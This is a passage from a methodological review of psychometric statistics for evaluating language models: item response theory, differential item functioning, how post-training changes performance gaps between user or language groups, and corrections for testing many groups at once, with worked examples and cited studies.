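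The standard errors may also be too small, because they come from the usual formula, which treats the models as independent. With 102 models and success rates near 50%, a shift between languages has a standard error of about 0.28, so anything above 0.55 is significant at the 5% level before correcting for multiple tests. If the models came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the standard error would be 0.54 and the threshold 1.06, and many of the flags might disappear. But every model answered both versions, which probably makes the true standard errors somewhat smaller. A placebo comparison with reworded English items would give a rough count of false alarms.

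Even if the DIF rates are overestimated, shifts this large make it hard to believe that translation keeps every item's difficulty fixed. But they do not by themselves refute Zhang and colleagues' conclusions about ability, since shifts in opposite directions largely cancel over hundreds of items. Only the average shift would bias those conclusions, and Dhar and colleagues cannot measure it because, with their anchors, it also appears as a difference in ability.

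Lior, Frostig and colleagues (2026) present Multilingual-IRT in *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*. It gives each item a general difficulty plus a deviation for each language, and adjusts each model's ability by language. It also estimates separately how sharply an item's content and its language distinguish between models. They fitted it to 25 models in 29 languages. On unseen answers, its cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes, was 11–16% lower than that of the best accuracy-based method. It found possible translation errors in all 28 languages other than English, whereas accuracy-based methods found them mostly in a few.

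Large deviations help identify which translations a native speaker should check first. They still require a rule for separating a language's average difficulty from models' ability in that language. We cannot validate this rule by checking whether it improves predictions, because moving a constant from one to the other leaves every prediction unchanged.

### What cancels when the items stay the same

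A study of post-training has an advantage over both comparisons of languages because it tests every version of an item before and after training. If a version's difficulty stays fixed, it cancels from that group's gain in log-odds, so the two versions need not be equally difficult. Measuring a change in the gap between groups therefore requires only that each version of an item keep the same difficulty from one checkpoint to the next, whereas measuring the gap at a single checkpoint requires scalar invariance between the groups.

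Differences in discrimination do not cancel. Suppose ability rises by 1.0 for both groups, and every item has a discrimination of 1.0, except that a third of the items have 0.4 in B's version. On those items, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so the average gap over the whole test widens by 0.2 even though ability rose equally. The metric test can detect this because only some items have unequal discriminations. If all of B's discriminations were lower by the same proportion, no test could distinguish that from a smaller gain in ability. Guessing also prevents exact cancellation, because the log-odds are then no longer simply ability minus difficulty.

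Post-training may itself change the difficulty of one group's version, for example by teaching the model to misread a grammatical form that appears in a third of the dialect items. The average change across items then appears as a smaller gain in ability for group B, and each item's deviation from that average appears as new DIF. An evaluator who wants to know how much worse the model now serves group B should use the total change on each item, which includes both.

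To find out how adaptation changed Krikri, researchers could compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the same Greek and English questions. Any drop in scores caused by translation would cancel out if it is the same for both models, including the drop that may be inflating the local language's advantage.

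## Modelling post-training as a treatment that acts on items and groups

The regression that tests for a gap change has four coefficients: the starting level, the training effect, the gap before training and the change in the gap. Each has a single value for the whole test. If the coefficients can also vary by item, one equation is enough to estimate the average gap change, identify the items that contribute to it and find the DIF that post-training created or removed.

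log-odds of a correct answer = ability + item easiness + (training effect + item-specific training effect) × after + (group effect + item-by-group effect) × A + (gap change + item-by-group-by-training effect) × after × A

"After" is still 1 for the later checkpoint and 0 for the earlier one. "A" is now ½ for version A and −½ for version B, so the training effect is the average of the two groups' gains. Easiness is difficulty with its sign reversed.

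| Term | Question it answers | Anchor items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | How well did the earlier checkpoint do on an average item? | None |
| Item easiness | Which items did it find easy? | None |
| Training effect | Did post-training raise the model's ability? | Items whose difficulty post-training left unchanged |
| Group effect | How large was the gap before post-training? | Items that are equally difficult in both versions |
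| Gap change | Did post-training raise ability more for one group? | Items whose two versions changed in difficulty by the same amount, if at all |
| Item-specific training effect | Which items did post-training help most? | As for the training effect |
| Item-by-group effect | Which items already had DIF? | As for the group effect |
| Item-by-group-by-training effect | On which items did post-training create or remove DIF? | As for the gap change |

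Suppose version A of an item goes from 0.6 to 2.2 in log-odds, and version B goes from −0.4 to 0.6. The table compares the item with the average for the whole test.

| | This item | Test average | The item's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level before training | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Training effect | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Gap before training | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gap change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The item already had DIF of 0.6 in favour of group A, and post-training added another 0.4. The evaluator can estimate the figures for "this item" without anchors, but needs anchors to separate the test average from the item's own effect if the average is to be interpreted as a change in ability. Standard software separates the two by assuming that each kind of item effect averages zero, which is wrong if most of the DIF favours one group.

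The R package lme4 fits this equation with the formula `correct ~ after * A + (after * A | item)`. Each item has four success rates and four effects, so the evaluator needs repeated answers to separate those effects from chance. With 20 answers per version at each checkpoint and success rates near 50%, one item's gap change has a standard error of 0.89. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1.0 on a single item, the evaluator needs about 125 answers per version at each checkpoint, or 500 in all.

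The software also pulls noisy item estimates towards the average. If the items' true gap changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, an item whose gap change appears to be 2.0 above the average after 20 answers gets an estimate only 0.48 above it. This reduces the risk of mistaking items with extreme results due to chance for the most affected items.

### How far a result depends on the choice of items

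Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix (2023), in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects With the Explanatory Item Response Model*, used item-specific treatment effects to study teaching programmes. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, applied the same idea to medicine. For a question with two possible answers, their model is

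log-odds = person's level + item location + (average effect + item-specific effect) × treated

The item-specific effects average zero, and the model estimates their standard deviation and their correlation with item location (easiness, on a test). Each effect is described as uniform DIF caused by the treatment. The combined model adds user groups to this equation.

In the simulation, the treatment had a true average effect of 0.20 log-odds, and its effects on individual items had a standard deviation of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Analyses that ignored this variation estimated the average effect about correctly. But when the variation was large, their standard errors were about 50% too small because they left out the uncertainty from the choice of items. With 12 items and a standard deviation of 0.4, that choice alone contributes a standard error of 0.4/√12, or about 0.12, which recruiting more patients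 does not reduce.

The researchers then analysed 24 trials of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, with data on 5,313 patients. Doctors had rated each patient's symptoms on a 17-item scale after six weeks. A negative treatment effect means fewer or milder symptoms.

| Analysis | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect on every item | −0.224 | 0.027 |
| Effects vary between items | −0.204 | 0.052 |

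The standard error nearly doubled, which reduces precision as much as discarding about three quarters of the patients would. The item effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, almost as large as the average effect. The 95% prediction interval for the effect on a similar symptom not on the scale ran from a large benefit (−0.58) to moderate harm (0.17).

Six items on the core symptoms of depression accounted for half of the variance in the item effects. The drugs' effect was −0.38 on those six and −0.11 on the other 11, which include sleep, digestion and sexual symptoms that SSRIs can worsen as side effects. A trial that used only the six core items would make the same drugs look much more effective. Similarly, a developer who tests only the kinds of task that post-training targeted will overstate the general gain, and may misjudge the change in the gap between groups if those tasks matter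 more to one group.

The right standard error depends on the claim. The smaller one is enough for a claim about these exact items, such as the questions on a fixed licensing exam. A claim about tasks like these needs the larger one, which the paired test of the gap change already gives because it uses the variation in d between items.

An analysis that ignores variation between items underestimates the standard error more as the number of repeated answers grows, because more answers reduce the noise but not the differences between items. Suppose a test has 1,000 items whose true gap changes have a standard deviation of 0.6 log-odds. Ignoring that variation makes the standard error 17% too small with 20 answers per success rate, and 57% too small with 200.

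The variation also matters to users. If the average gap change is 0.2 and gap changes are normally distributed across items with a standard deviation of 0.6, the gap narrows on about 37% of items even though it widens on average.

Item-specific effects seem to be common in human trials. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) applied the model to 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health. They describe several causes, two of which have clear counterparts in post-training. A course on fractions may improve scores only on the fraction questions in a general mathematics test. Practice in eliminating wrong options can make multiple-choice questions easier without improving open-ended answers. To test such an explanation, an evaluator can label each item by whether it has the relevant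 feature, then add terms to the model for how that feature changes the training effect and the gap change.

### An unequal gain that comes from the items

Item-specific training effects can also create a gap change even when post-training affects both groups identically. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and post-training adds 1 log-odds to every hard item and nothing to the easy ones, in both versions. Version A starts at 2 log-odds on easy items and 0 on hard ones, and version B starts at 0 and −2.

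| Group | Easy items | Hard items | Average accuracy | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% → 88% | 50% → 73% | 69.0% → 80.6% | 0.80 → 1.42 |
| B | 50% → 50% | 12% → 27% | 31.0% → 38.4% | −0.80 → −0.47 |

Group A gains 11.6 points and group B gains 7.5. In the log-odds of average accuracy, the gains are 0.62 and 0.33. Because A gained more on both scales, this result would pass the check of comparing points with log-odds, even though post-training had the same effect on each item in both versions. The gains differ because the hard items started at 50% accuracy for A, where adding 1 to the log-odds raises accuracy by 23 points, and at 12% for B, where it raises accuracy by 15.

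If post-training had instead added 1 log-odds to the easy items only, A would have gained 3.6 points and B 11.6. In this example, the group that starts behind gains more than the other group when post-training helps on easy items, and less when it helps on hard items.

A Rasch model that holds each item's difficulty fixed across checkpoints doesn't solve the problem. With the difficulties from before training, it estimates that ability rose by 0.72 for A and 0.41 for B. The combined model gives the right answer because it compares each item before and after training. The estimated gap between the groups is 2 on every item at both checkpoints, so the gap change and all the DIF terms are zero. The training effect is 0.5, with item-specific effects of 0.5 on hard items and −0.5 on easy ones.

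The example also shows that the estimated changes in ability and item difficulty depend on which items the evaluator uses as anchors. With the easy items as anchors, post-training left ability unchanged and made the hard items easier by 1. With the hard items as anchors, it raised ability by 1 and made the easy items harder by 1. The gap change is zero with either set of anchors.

Group A's users benefited more because of the mix of items that post-training helped with, not because of neglect of group B. Training that also helped with easy items would do more for group B.

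Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2024) proved in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that this problem is general. A treatment that helps some people more than others can produce the same pattern of gains in total scores as one that improves performance on some items more than others. In their smallest example, with three people and three items, a treatment that makes easy items easier and hard items harder looks just like one that helps weaker students most. Their solution is to fit a model that includes both kinds of effect to the answers to individual items. In the simulations for the antidepressant study, the usual analysis found that treatment effects depended on patients' starting point when they did not, and the model with both kinds of effect removed this bias.

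Their evidence from a real trial is weaker. The trial tested a reading programme on 2,174 first- and second-grade pupils, using 20 questions. The usual analysis suggested that the programme helped stronger readers more, with an interaction of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.04. When the analysis allowed effects to vary between items, the interaction fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. They conclude that the items explain the pattern, since the programme had its largest effects on the hardest questions (a correlation of −0.74 between easiness and effect). But that correction removed only a quarter of the interaction. Effects did clearly vary between items. In the antidepressant trials, the same correction barely changed the interaction, from −0.015 to −0.024.

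So the size of the distortion in practice is uncertain, but it is probably largest when the groups start at very different levels and post-training mainly affects items at one end of the difficulty range. An evaluator can look for it by plotting each item's gain in log-odds against its starting level, separately for each group. In the invented example, both plots show gains of 1 for the hard items and 0 for the easy ones.

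### When the effect varies between individuals

Hierarchical IRT estimates a treatment's effect on ability directly from the answers. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, object that it requires the treatment to affect everyone equally. In their simulation, untreated people's scores on the underlying trait had a standard deviation of 1. The model recovered the effect when the treatment added exactly 2 to everyone's score, but its estimate was substantially biased when the treatment added 2 on average and the effect varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.

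A likely reason is the unit of measurement. The model sets the standard deviation of the trait to 1 among both treated and untreated people, but the varying effects raised it to √2, or about 1.41, among the treated. If the model's unit falls between the two, at about 1.22, an effect of 2 becomes 1.63. The model of Gilbert and colleagues also assumes equal spread in both groups, but it should be less sensitive to the problem because it gives every item a discrimination of 1, so the unit comes from the items rather than from the spread of the people.

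The objection doesn't apply to a study of two particular checkpoints, because there is no population of individuals whose effects could vary and the equation gives each combination of checkpoint and user group its own level.

The objection does apply to a study of many language models, but a developer can keep a copy of each model from before training, so the evaluator can measure every model's gain directly. Medical researchers can't observe a drug's effect on an individual patient in this way, because each patient in a trial takes either the drug or the placebo. Adding `(after * A | model)` to the R formula lets the training effect and the change in the gap differ between models. In a randomised trial of users, each person works with only one checkpoint, so the objection applies in full.

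Fu and Green prefer to combine many items into a few scores and analyse those with a linear model, which allows effects to vary. For a study of user groups, this brings back the earlier problem, because a combined score can't distinguish an effect on groups from an effect on items. A more cautious method that they also describe analyses each outcome separately, without assuming that the outcomes share an underlying trait. The equivalent here is to calculate each item's total gap change from its four success rates and average the results. If that average is close to the gap change from the combined model, assumptions about the spread of abilities are probably not driving the result. (Items at 0% or 100% need many repeated answers or a small correction, because their log-odds are infinite.)

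### Why repeated answers are not new examinees

IRT normally needs many examinees, and there are few language models by comparison. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four ways of fitting IRT models in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network method like the one in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

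Two checkpoints and two user groups give only four rows of data, far fewer than IRT software is designed for. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* cites Jiang and colleagues' results as a reason to check whether a method recovers the item values in a dataset of the size being used. An evaluator can do this by simulating answers with a known gap change and known DIF, using the real numbers of models and items, and then fitting the IRT model to the simulated answers.

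If an evaluator runs each checkpoint 1,000 times and treats the runs as 2,000 examinees, IRT software will fit the data but give misleading results. IRT estimates an item's discrimination from whether examinees who do well on other items also do well on that one. Independent runs of one checkpoint all have the same ability, so they contain no such pattern. In the pooled data, the only pattern comes from the difference between the checkpoints.

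Suppose post-training raises ability by 1. An item that gains 2 log-odds will appear to have a discrimination of 2, and one that gains 0.5 will appear to have a discrimination of 0.5. The software will mislabel the item-specific training effects as discriminations and report small standard errors, as if the estimates came from 2,000 different examinees.

Data from a second user group can help. In the earlier example, the groups differed by 2 log-odds on both easy and hard items. This suggests that the two kinds of item discriminate equally well and that the training effect itself differed between easy and hard items. This reasoning assumes the items are free of DIF, so answers from other models would be better evidence.

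Repeated answers are still useful for measuring success rates. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) simulated tests of 100 questions and fitted IRT models to either single right-or-wrong answers or success probabilities. The models fitted to probabilities recovered the Rasch difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while those fitted to single answers needed at least 64.

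The result with those two test-takers is less impressive than it sounds. The simulated probabilities had an error of only 0.01, and reaching that precision by repeated sampling takes about 2,500 answers per question when the success rate is near 50%. The simulated test-takers also followed the Rasch model exactly, so they all found the same items hard, and one or two were enough to identify those items. Real models have their own strengths and weaknesses, so we can learn little about the rest from precise data on two of them. Even in the simulation, estimates for the two-parameter model were much less accurate.

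### Checkpoints as examinees and borrowed item values

An evaluator can get more rows of data by saving checkpoints throughout training. Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints of small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, and 37,682 questions. The checkpoints came from 25 mixtures of training data and 14 model sizes, or 350 combinations with about 19 checkpoints each. Successive checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because they share most of what they have learned. If their strengths and weaknesses on individual items had a correlation of 0.8 within each combination, the 6,612 checkpoints would provide about as much information as 430 independent models.

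Saving 20 checkpoints during one post-training run would add even less information about how such training usually affects an item, because all 20 come from the same run. But they would show when a gap opened. For example, if the model stops improving on group B's versions of legal questions halfway through, the developer can look at what changed in the training data at that point.

Another option is to borrow item values from a larger pool of models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from 102 models on a public leaderboard, then held those values fixed to estimate the abilities of other models' pretraining checkpoints. Because the item values didn't depend on the checkpoints being tested, even a single checkpoint could get an ability estimate.

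Discriminations borrowed from a pool of models can show whether an unusual gain is an item-specific training effect. If an item has a discrimination of 2 in the pool and post-training raised ability by 1, the evaluator should expect a gain of 2 log-odds. The same gain on an item with a discrimination of 1 is 1 log-odds more than expected. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies a similar approach to more than 5,000 safety questions answered by 192 models. Using item values from that pool, its methods could also detect unannounced changes to a model.

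Using borrowed values in a study of user groups has two problems. Hofmann and colleagues studied pretraining, so they left post-trained models out of their pool. If post-training usually makes some items easier than a general rise in ability would, values from base models will make every post-trained checkpoint look unusual on those items. Truong and colleagues also warn that difficulties from one evaluation setup may not carry over to another.

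The other obstacle is that public pools usually contain answers to only one wording of each question. Using the original wording's difficulty and discrimination for the dialect version assumes that the item has no DIF, which is part of what the evaluator wants to test. Errors in discrimination matter most, because they don't cancel out of the change in the gap.

The best pool would contain the base and post-trained versions of many models, each tested on both group versions of every item. The evaluator could then estimate how post-training usually affects each item and compare one developer's checkpoint with that estimate. Suppose that, in this checkpoint, version B of an item gained 1.5 log-odds less than version A. If most other models show the same difference, the cause probably lies in the item or in something common to developers' training. If they don't, the developer's own training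 data is the first place to look for the cause.

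## Testing many groups at once

An evaluator with 20 user groups and 500 items can run 10,000 tests, each checking whether post-training helped one group more or less than the others on one item. If post-training had helped every group equally, testing at the 5% level would still flag about 500 differences. Suppose instead that 100 of the differences are real and the tests detect 80 of them. The other 9,900 tests would add about 495 false flags, so roughly six in seven flags would be wrong.

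The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The evaluator then flags a result only if its p-value is below 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%. But detecting an effect of a given size takes about 3.7 times as many answers. For a gap change of 1.0 log-odds on a single item, the evaluator would need about 465 answers per version at each checkpoint instead of 125.

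### One overall test

Before looking for particular groups, the evaluator can test whether the groups' gains differ at all. For each group, take the gain minus the average gain, divide by the standard error, and square the result. With 20 independent and equally precise estimates, the sum of these squares exceeds 30.1 only 5% of the time if the true gains are equal. (Versions of the same item are usually correlated, so in practice the evaluator needs a bootstrap to set the cutoff.)

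Suppose ten groups are 1.5 standard errors above the average and ten are 1.5 below it. No single group stands out, but the squared deviations sum to 20 × 1.5² = 45 (p < 0.001).

The overall test is worse at finding one badly served group. If one group is 3.5 standard errors below the average and the other 19 add 16 to the sum, the total is 28.25 (p = 0.08). Yet that group's own p-value is 0.0005, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups. Running both the overall test and a test of the most extreme group, each at the 2.5% level, is therefore safer than stopping when the overall test is not significant.

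The same idea works for items. Testing each item once across all 20 groups reduces the number of tests from 10,000 to 500. Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression both have generalised versions that do this. *Evaluating Four Methods for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in Large-Scale Assessments* (Kaptur and Zhang, 2024) compares them with two other methods in simulations.

### Controlling the share of false flags

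The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. With a limit of 10%, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a cutoff of its rank × 10% / the number of tests.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its cutoff.
4. Flag that result and all those ranked before it.

| Rank | p-value | Cutoff | At or below the cutoff? |
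|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.28 to 0.93 | 0.06 to 0.10 | No |

In this invented list, the procedure flags the first four results, including the third, which misses its own cutoff. Testing at 10% without a correction would flag five, and Bonferroni at 10% would flag two.

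If the procedure flags 40 items, the evaluator should expect up to about four of them to be mistakes. The flags closest to the cutoff are the most doubtful.

An evaluator can also combine the procedure with an overall test of each item. If the procedure flags 50 of the 500 items, the evaluator can apply it again to the 20 groups within each flagged item. The limit for this second step should be 10% × 50/500 = 1%, because the evaluator has already selected the items with the most extreme results.

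### Partial pooling of small groups

Small groups often produce the most extreme estimates by chance. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. The combined model treats items the same way.

pooled estimate = average + weight × (estimate − average)

weight = variance between groups / (variance between groups + standard error²)

Suppose true gains vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2 points, and two groups each appear to have gained 6 points less than average. The larger group has a standard error of 1 point, so its weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and its pooled shortfall is 4.8 points. The smaller group has a standard error of 4 points, so its weight is 0.2 and its pooled shortfall is 1.2 points.

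The pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide a real shortfall in a small group after post-training. The smaller group's 95% interval after pooling runs from a shortfall of 4.7 points to an advantage of 2.3, so the estimated shortfall of 1.2 points is no evidence that the group is fine. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) prefers confidence intervals to similar Bayesian models, which it says may give more accurate estimates but are less suitable for statistical and ethical evaluation. An evaluator can report both, using pooled estimates to decide which groups to study next and unpooled intervals to support claims about a group.

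### A penalty on every pair of groups

Penalised DIF methods estimate a separate difficulty and discrimination for each item in each group, and maximise the log-likelihood minus a penalty on differences between groups. The penalty shrinks small differences to exactly zero, and the items left with no differences serve as anchors.

Most such methods penalise only differences from a reference group, so they never compare two focal groups directly, and the choice of reference can change the results. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, instead penalise differences between all pairs of groups.

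penalty = strength × sum of min(size of difference, cap)

Suppose an item is equally difficult for four groups, but noise gives estimates of 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The absolute differences from the first group add up to 0.2, while those across all six pairs add up to 0.6, so the pairwise penalty shrinks the estimates more strongly towards the correct answer of no difference. The cap stops the penalty from growing once a difference is clearly real. An ordinary lasso penalty has no cap, so it also shrinks large differences and biases the estimates.

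Lyu and colleagues tested the method on simulated ten-item tests. The table shows their results for difficulty with ten groups of 500 people, when four of the ten items had DIF.

| Penalty | Real differences found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, capped | 91% | 6% |
| All pairs, no cap | 95% | 28% |
| Reference group, levels off for large differences | 73% | 2% |
| Reference group, no cap | 32% | 19% |

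The comparison is somewhat hard on the methods that use a reference group. The researchers ran those once with each group as the reference and counted a difference between two groups only if both runs found it. (A looser rule gave too many false flags.)

Differences in discrimination were much harder to detect. The pairwise method detected 35% of them in the same simulation, and 13% when group sizes were unequal and the smallest groups had 250 people. The simulated shifts in difficulty were also large, 1 or 1.5 log-odds from the first group. An evaluator with 150 related language models has far less information than was available in these simulations.

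The usual assumption that most differences are zero may also be wrong. Lyu and colleagues applied a method that relies on this assumption to 19 science questions answered by students in ten countries and economies, and found DIF in all 19. Most pairs of countries differed on more than half the questions. With so many differences, the method has little basis for choosing anchors. Indonesia and the United Kingdom had the most flags, probably because they had the most students in the data, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how badly a test suits a group.

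### The Group Exponential Lasso

An item with an idiom that confuses the model in one dialect may well confuse it in others. The Group Exponential Lasso uses this kind of pattern. *The Group Exponential Lasso for Bi-Level Variable Selection* (Breheny, 2015) developed the method for genetics, where several variants of one gene may affect the same disease. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, adapts it to DIF.

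The penalty applies jointly to an item's DIF effects, one for each group. As these effects grow, the penalty on each further effect falls.

penalty rate = strength × exp(−coupling × sum of the item's effects, ignoring signs / strength)

With a strength of 0.2 and a coupling of 0.25, an effect is penalized at a rate of 0.2 if the item has no effects in other groups. If the item's effects in other groups already add up to 1, the rate falls to about 0.06, so a much smaller effect can remain nonzero. With a coupling near zero, the method becomes an ordinary lasso.

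In the dissertation's simulations, the method recovered small effects in individual groups that the lasso and similar penalties missed. It should help least when an item has DIF in only one group, because there are no effects in other groups to lower the penalty. It may also produce more false flags on items with real DIF in several groups, because the lower penalty also applies to chance differences in the remaining groups. Breheny warns that the fitting procedure can stop at a local optimum, so an evaluator should try several starting points.

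### The psychometric alignment method

In psychometrics, "alignment" is a method for putting many groups on one scale. It is unrelated to AI alignment. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) describe the method in *IRT studies of many groups*.

As in robust scaling, the analyst first fits an IRT model to each group separately. The method then adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each group's ability to make the items' properties as similar as possible across all pairs of groups. It does this by minimising a sum in which each remaining difference contributes roughly the square root of its size. One difference of 0.9 adds about 0.95, while nine differences of 0.1 add about 2.85, so the method tends to leave a few large differences rather than many small ones. Unlike the penalties above, these adjustments do not change how well the model fits the data.

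Muthén and Asparouhov applied the method to 17 civics questions that students in 14 countries answered in 1999 and 2009, treating each country in each year as a separate group. About 22% of the item properties differed significantly between groups, which is within their rule of thumb that up to 25% is probably safe. In earlier simulations with 60 groups, results were satisfactory with 1,000 people per group and at most 20% of the properties differing. An evaluator could similarly treat 20 user groups at two checkpoints as 40 groups.

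To check the result, they simulated data from their own estimates and analysed it again. The estimated group averages had a correlation of 0.996 with the true ones, above the 0.98 they consider necessary. This is a useful check on noise, but it assumes the original solution is correct. Like robust scaling, the method picks the wrong zero point if most items shifted by the same amount in one group, and the simulation would not reveal the mistake. The correlation can also be high when the estimate for a single group is wrong. With averages this spread out, one of the 28 could be off by 0.5, about a standard deviation, and the correlation would still be about 0.98.

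### Crossed groups

Testing dialect and education separately can miss a difference that appears only in combinations of the two. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size and the figures are gains in percentage points.

| | Less education | More education | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Another dialect | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

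Post-training did not change the overall gap between dialect and standard English speakers or between education levels, but among speakers with less education, dialect speakers gained 4 points less than standard English speakers.

Crossing features quickly produces small groups. If 10% of 2,000 logged users speak a dialect and 20% of those left school early, only 40 people remain. With one request each, the standard error of their gain could easily be 9 points. (With parallel group versions, the limit is the number of items that people can write, so a small population can still have a large test.)

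Partial pooling can start from what the separate features predict.

group's gain = average + dialect effect + education effect + remainder

The evaluator shrinks the remainders towards zero. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points and the group's standard error is 9, its remainder keeps only about 5% of its measured size. The group's estimate then depends almost entirely on the assumption that the effects of dialect and education add up, which is the assumption that crossing the groups was meant to test. The University of Washington dissertation uses a related model for 6,005 combinations of prompt settings, such as the order and format of answer options. A small set of tasks showed shifts in difficulty that the separate settings did not explain, and the dissertation attributes these shifts to ambiguity in the tasks.

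Crossed groups often produce more flags in human testing. Russell, Szendey and Li (2022) found that three of four DIF methods flagged a substantially larger share of comparisons when they crossed the groups. Some of those flags may be false. The dissertation *Culturally Responsive Measurement* warns that many comparisons between small groups often inflate the false alarm rate. Crossed groups also overlap with the broader groups that contain them, so their tests are not independent, and *Beg to DIFfer* (2025) points out that a Bonferroni correction for false alarms is then too strict.

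Lyu and colleagues crossed gender with native language in an English test and found DIF in 27 of 234 items. Women and men differed on 21 items among native Mandarin speakers, but on only a few among native speakers of Arabic, English, Hindi and Portuguese. This could reflect a real interaction between gender and native language, but the two Mandarin groups were also the largest, which made their differences easier to detect, and the analysis treated blanks in the same passage as independent items.

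### Bounds that hold for every group at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that covers all the groups in a large family, including overlapping ones. To apply it to post-training, an evaluator would calculate the change in score on each logged request, then subtract the average change for all users from each group's average change. The method gives a lower limit on this difference for every group.

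1. Resample the data with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far the new difference exceeds the original one, and scale this error by the group's size.
3. Record the largest scaled error across all groups.
4. Repeat many times and find the 95th percentile of these largest errors.
5. Undo the scaling for each group and subtract the result from its original difference.

With enough data, there is a 95% chance that all the limits are correct at once, so the evaluator can pick the worst group after seeing the results and still rely on its limit. The guarantee also covers some infinite families, such as every possible age range, but not groups outside the chosen family. It assumes independent data points, so an evaluator with several requests per user should resample users rather than individual requests.

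The guarantee is approximate in small samples. In simulations with a 90% target, all the limits held in 81% to 87% of runs with 100 to 400 data points, and in 88% to 91% of runs with 1,600. The limits are also weak for small groups. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, halving a group's size makes its margin about 41% wider. But below a chosen size, such as 1% of the data, halving the group's size makes the margin four times as wide.

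Certifying that a group is well served requires this strict guarantee, because a mistake could leave a real problem in place. Flagging a group for further study is less risky, so Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure there. They applied it to COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

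Their proof for flagging covers groups that do not overlap, or overlapping groups with outcomes scored 0 or 1. A change in score can also be −1, so the proof does not cover changes in score for overlapping groups, although they expect the procedure to work in more cases than the proof covers.

### Searching for groups nobody named

The users post-training helped least may not match any group the evaluator thought to test. A regression tree can search for them. It splits users by the feature that best separates large gains from small ones, then splits each part again, and might end with a group such as "over 55 and writing in Spanish". *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning* (2015) builds trees for individual test items, so an analyst who suspects that an item's difficulty depends on age doesn't have to choose age bands in advance.

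Clustering methods look for groups without using named features. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) sorts test-takers into hidden classes by their answers, and advises caution when DIF affects much of the test. This method suits a trial in which people take the test, because if language models take it, the classes will be groups of models rather than users.

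Searching many groups can turn up apparent differences even when none exist. Suppose post-training helped 100 candidate groups equally, and each group's estimated gain has a standard error of 3 points. The worst group will typically appear to have gained about 7.5 points less than average. The evaluator therefore needs separate data to check any difference the search finds. Cherian and Candès suggest using half the data to grow the tree and the other half to test the groups it finds, with a correction for the number of groups. In this example, the group that looked worst in the first half would have an expected shortfall of zero in the second.

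All of a user's requests must go into the same half, or some of the chance patterns in the first half will reappear in the second. Splitting the data evenly makes the final intervals about 41% wider than using all of it would, which is a reasonable trade-off for a test that the search has not biased.

### Groups too small for a verdict

Audits that compare a single estimate with a fixed threshold ignore sampling error, a problem that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes as especially serious for small crossed groups. An evaluator should instead allow three outcomes: a change larger than the margin, a change smaller than the margin, and no verdict. The invented results below use a 3-point margin, the same variance as the earlier worked example, and 95% intervals corrected for testing 20 groups. A positive change means the group fell further behind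 the reference group.

| Group | Items | Gap change | Corrected interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8,000 | +6.0 | 3.9 to 8.1 | Gap widened by more than 3 points |
| Q | 8,000 | +0.4 | −1.7 to 2.5 | Change smaller than 3 points |
| R | 200 | +2.0 | −11.0 to 15.0 | No verdict |

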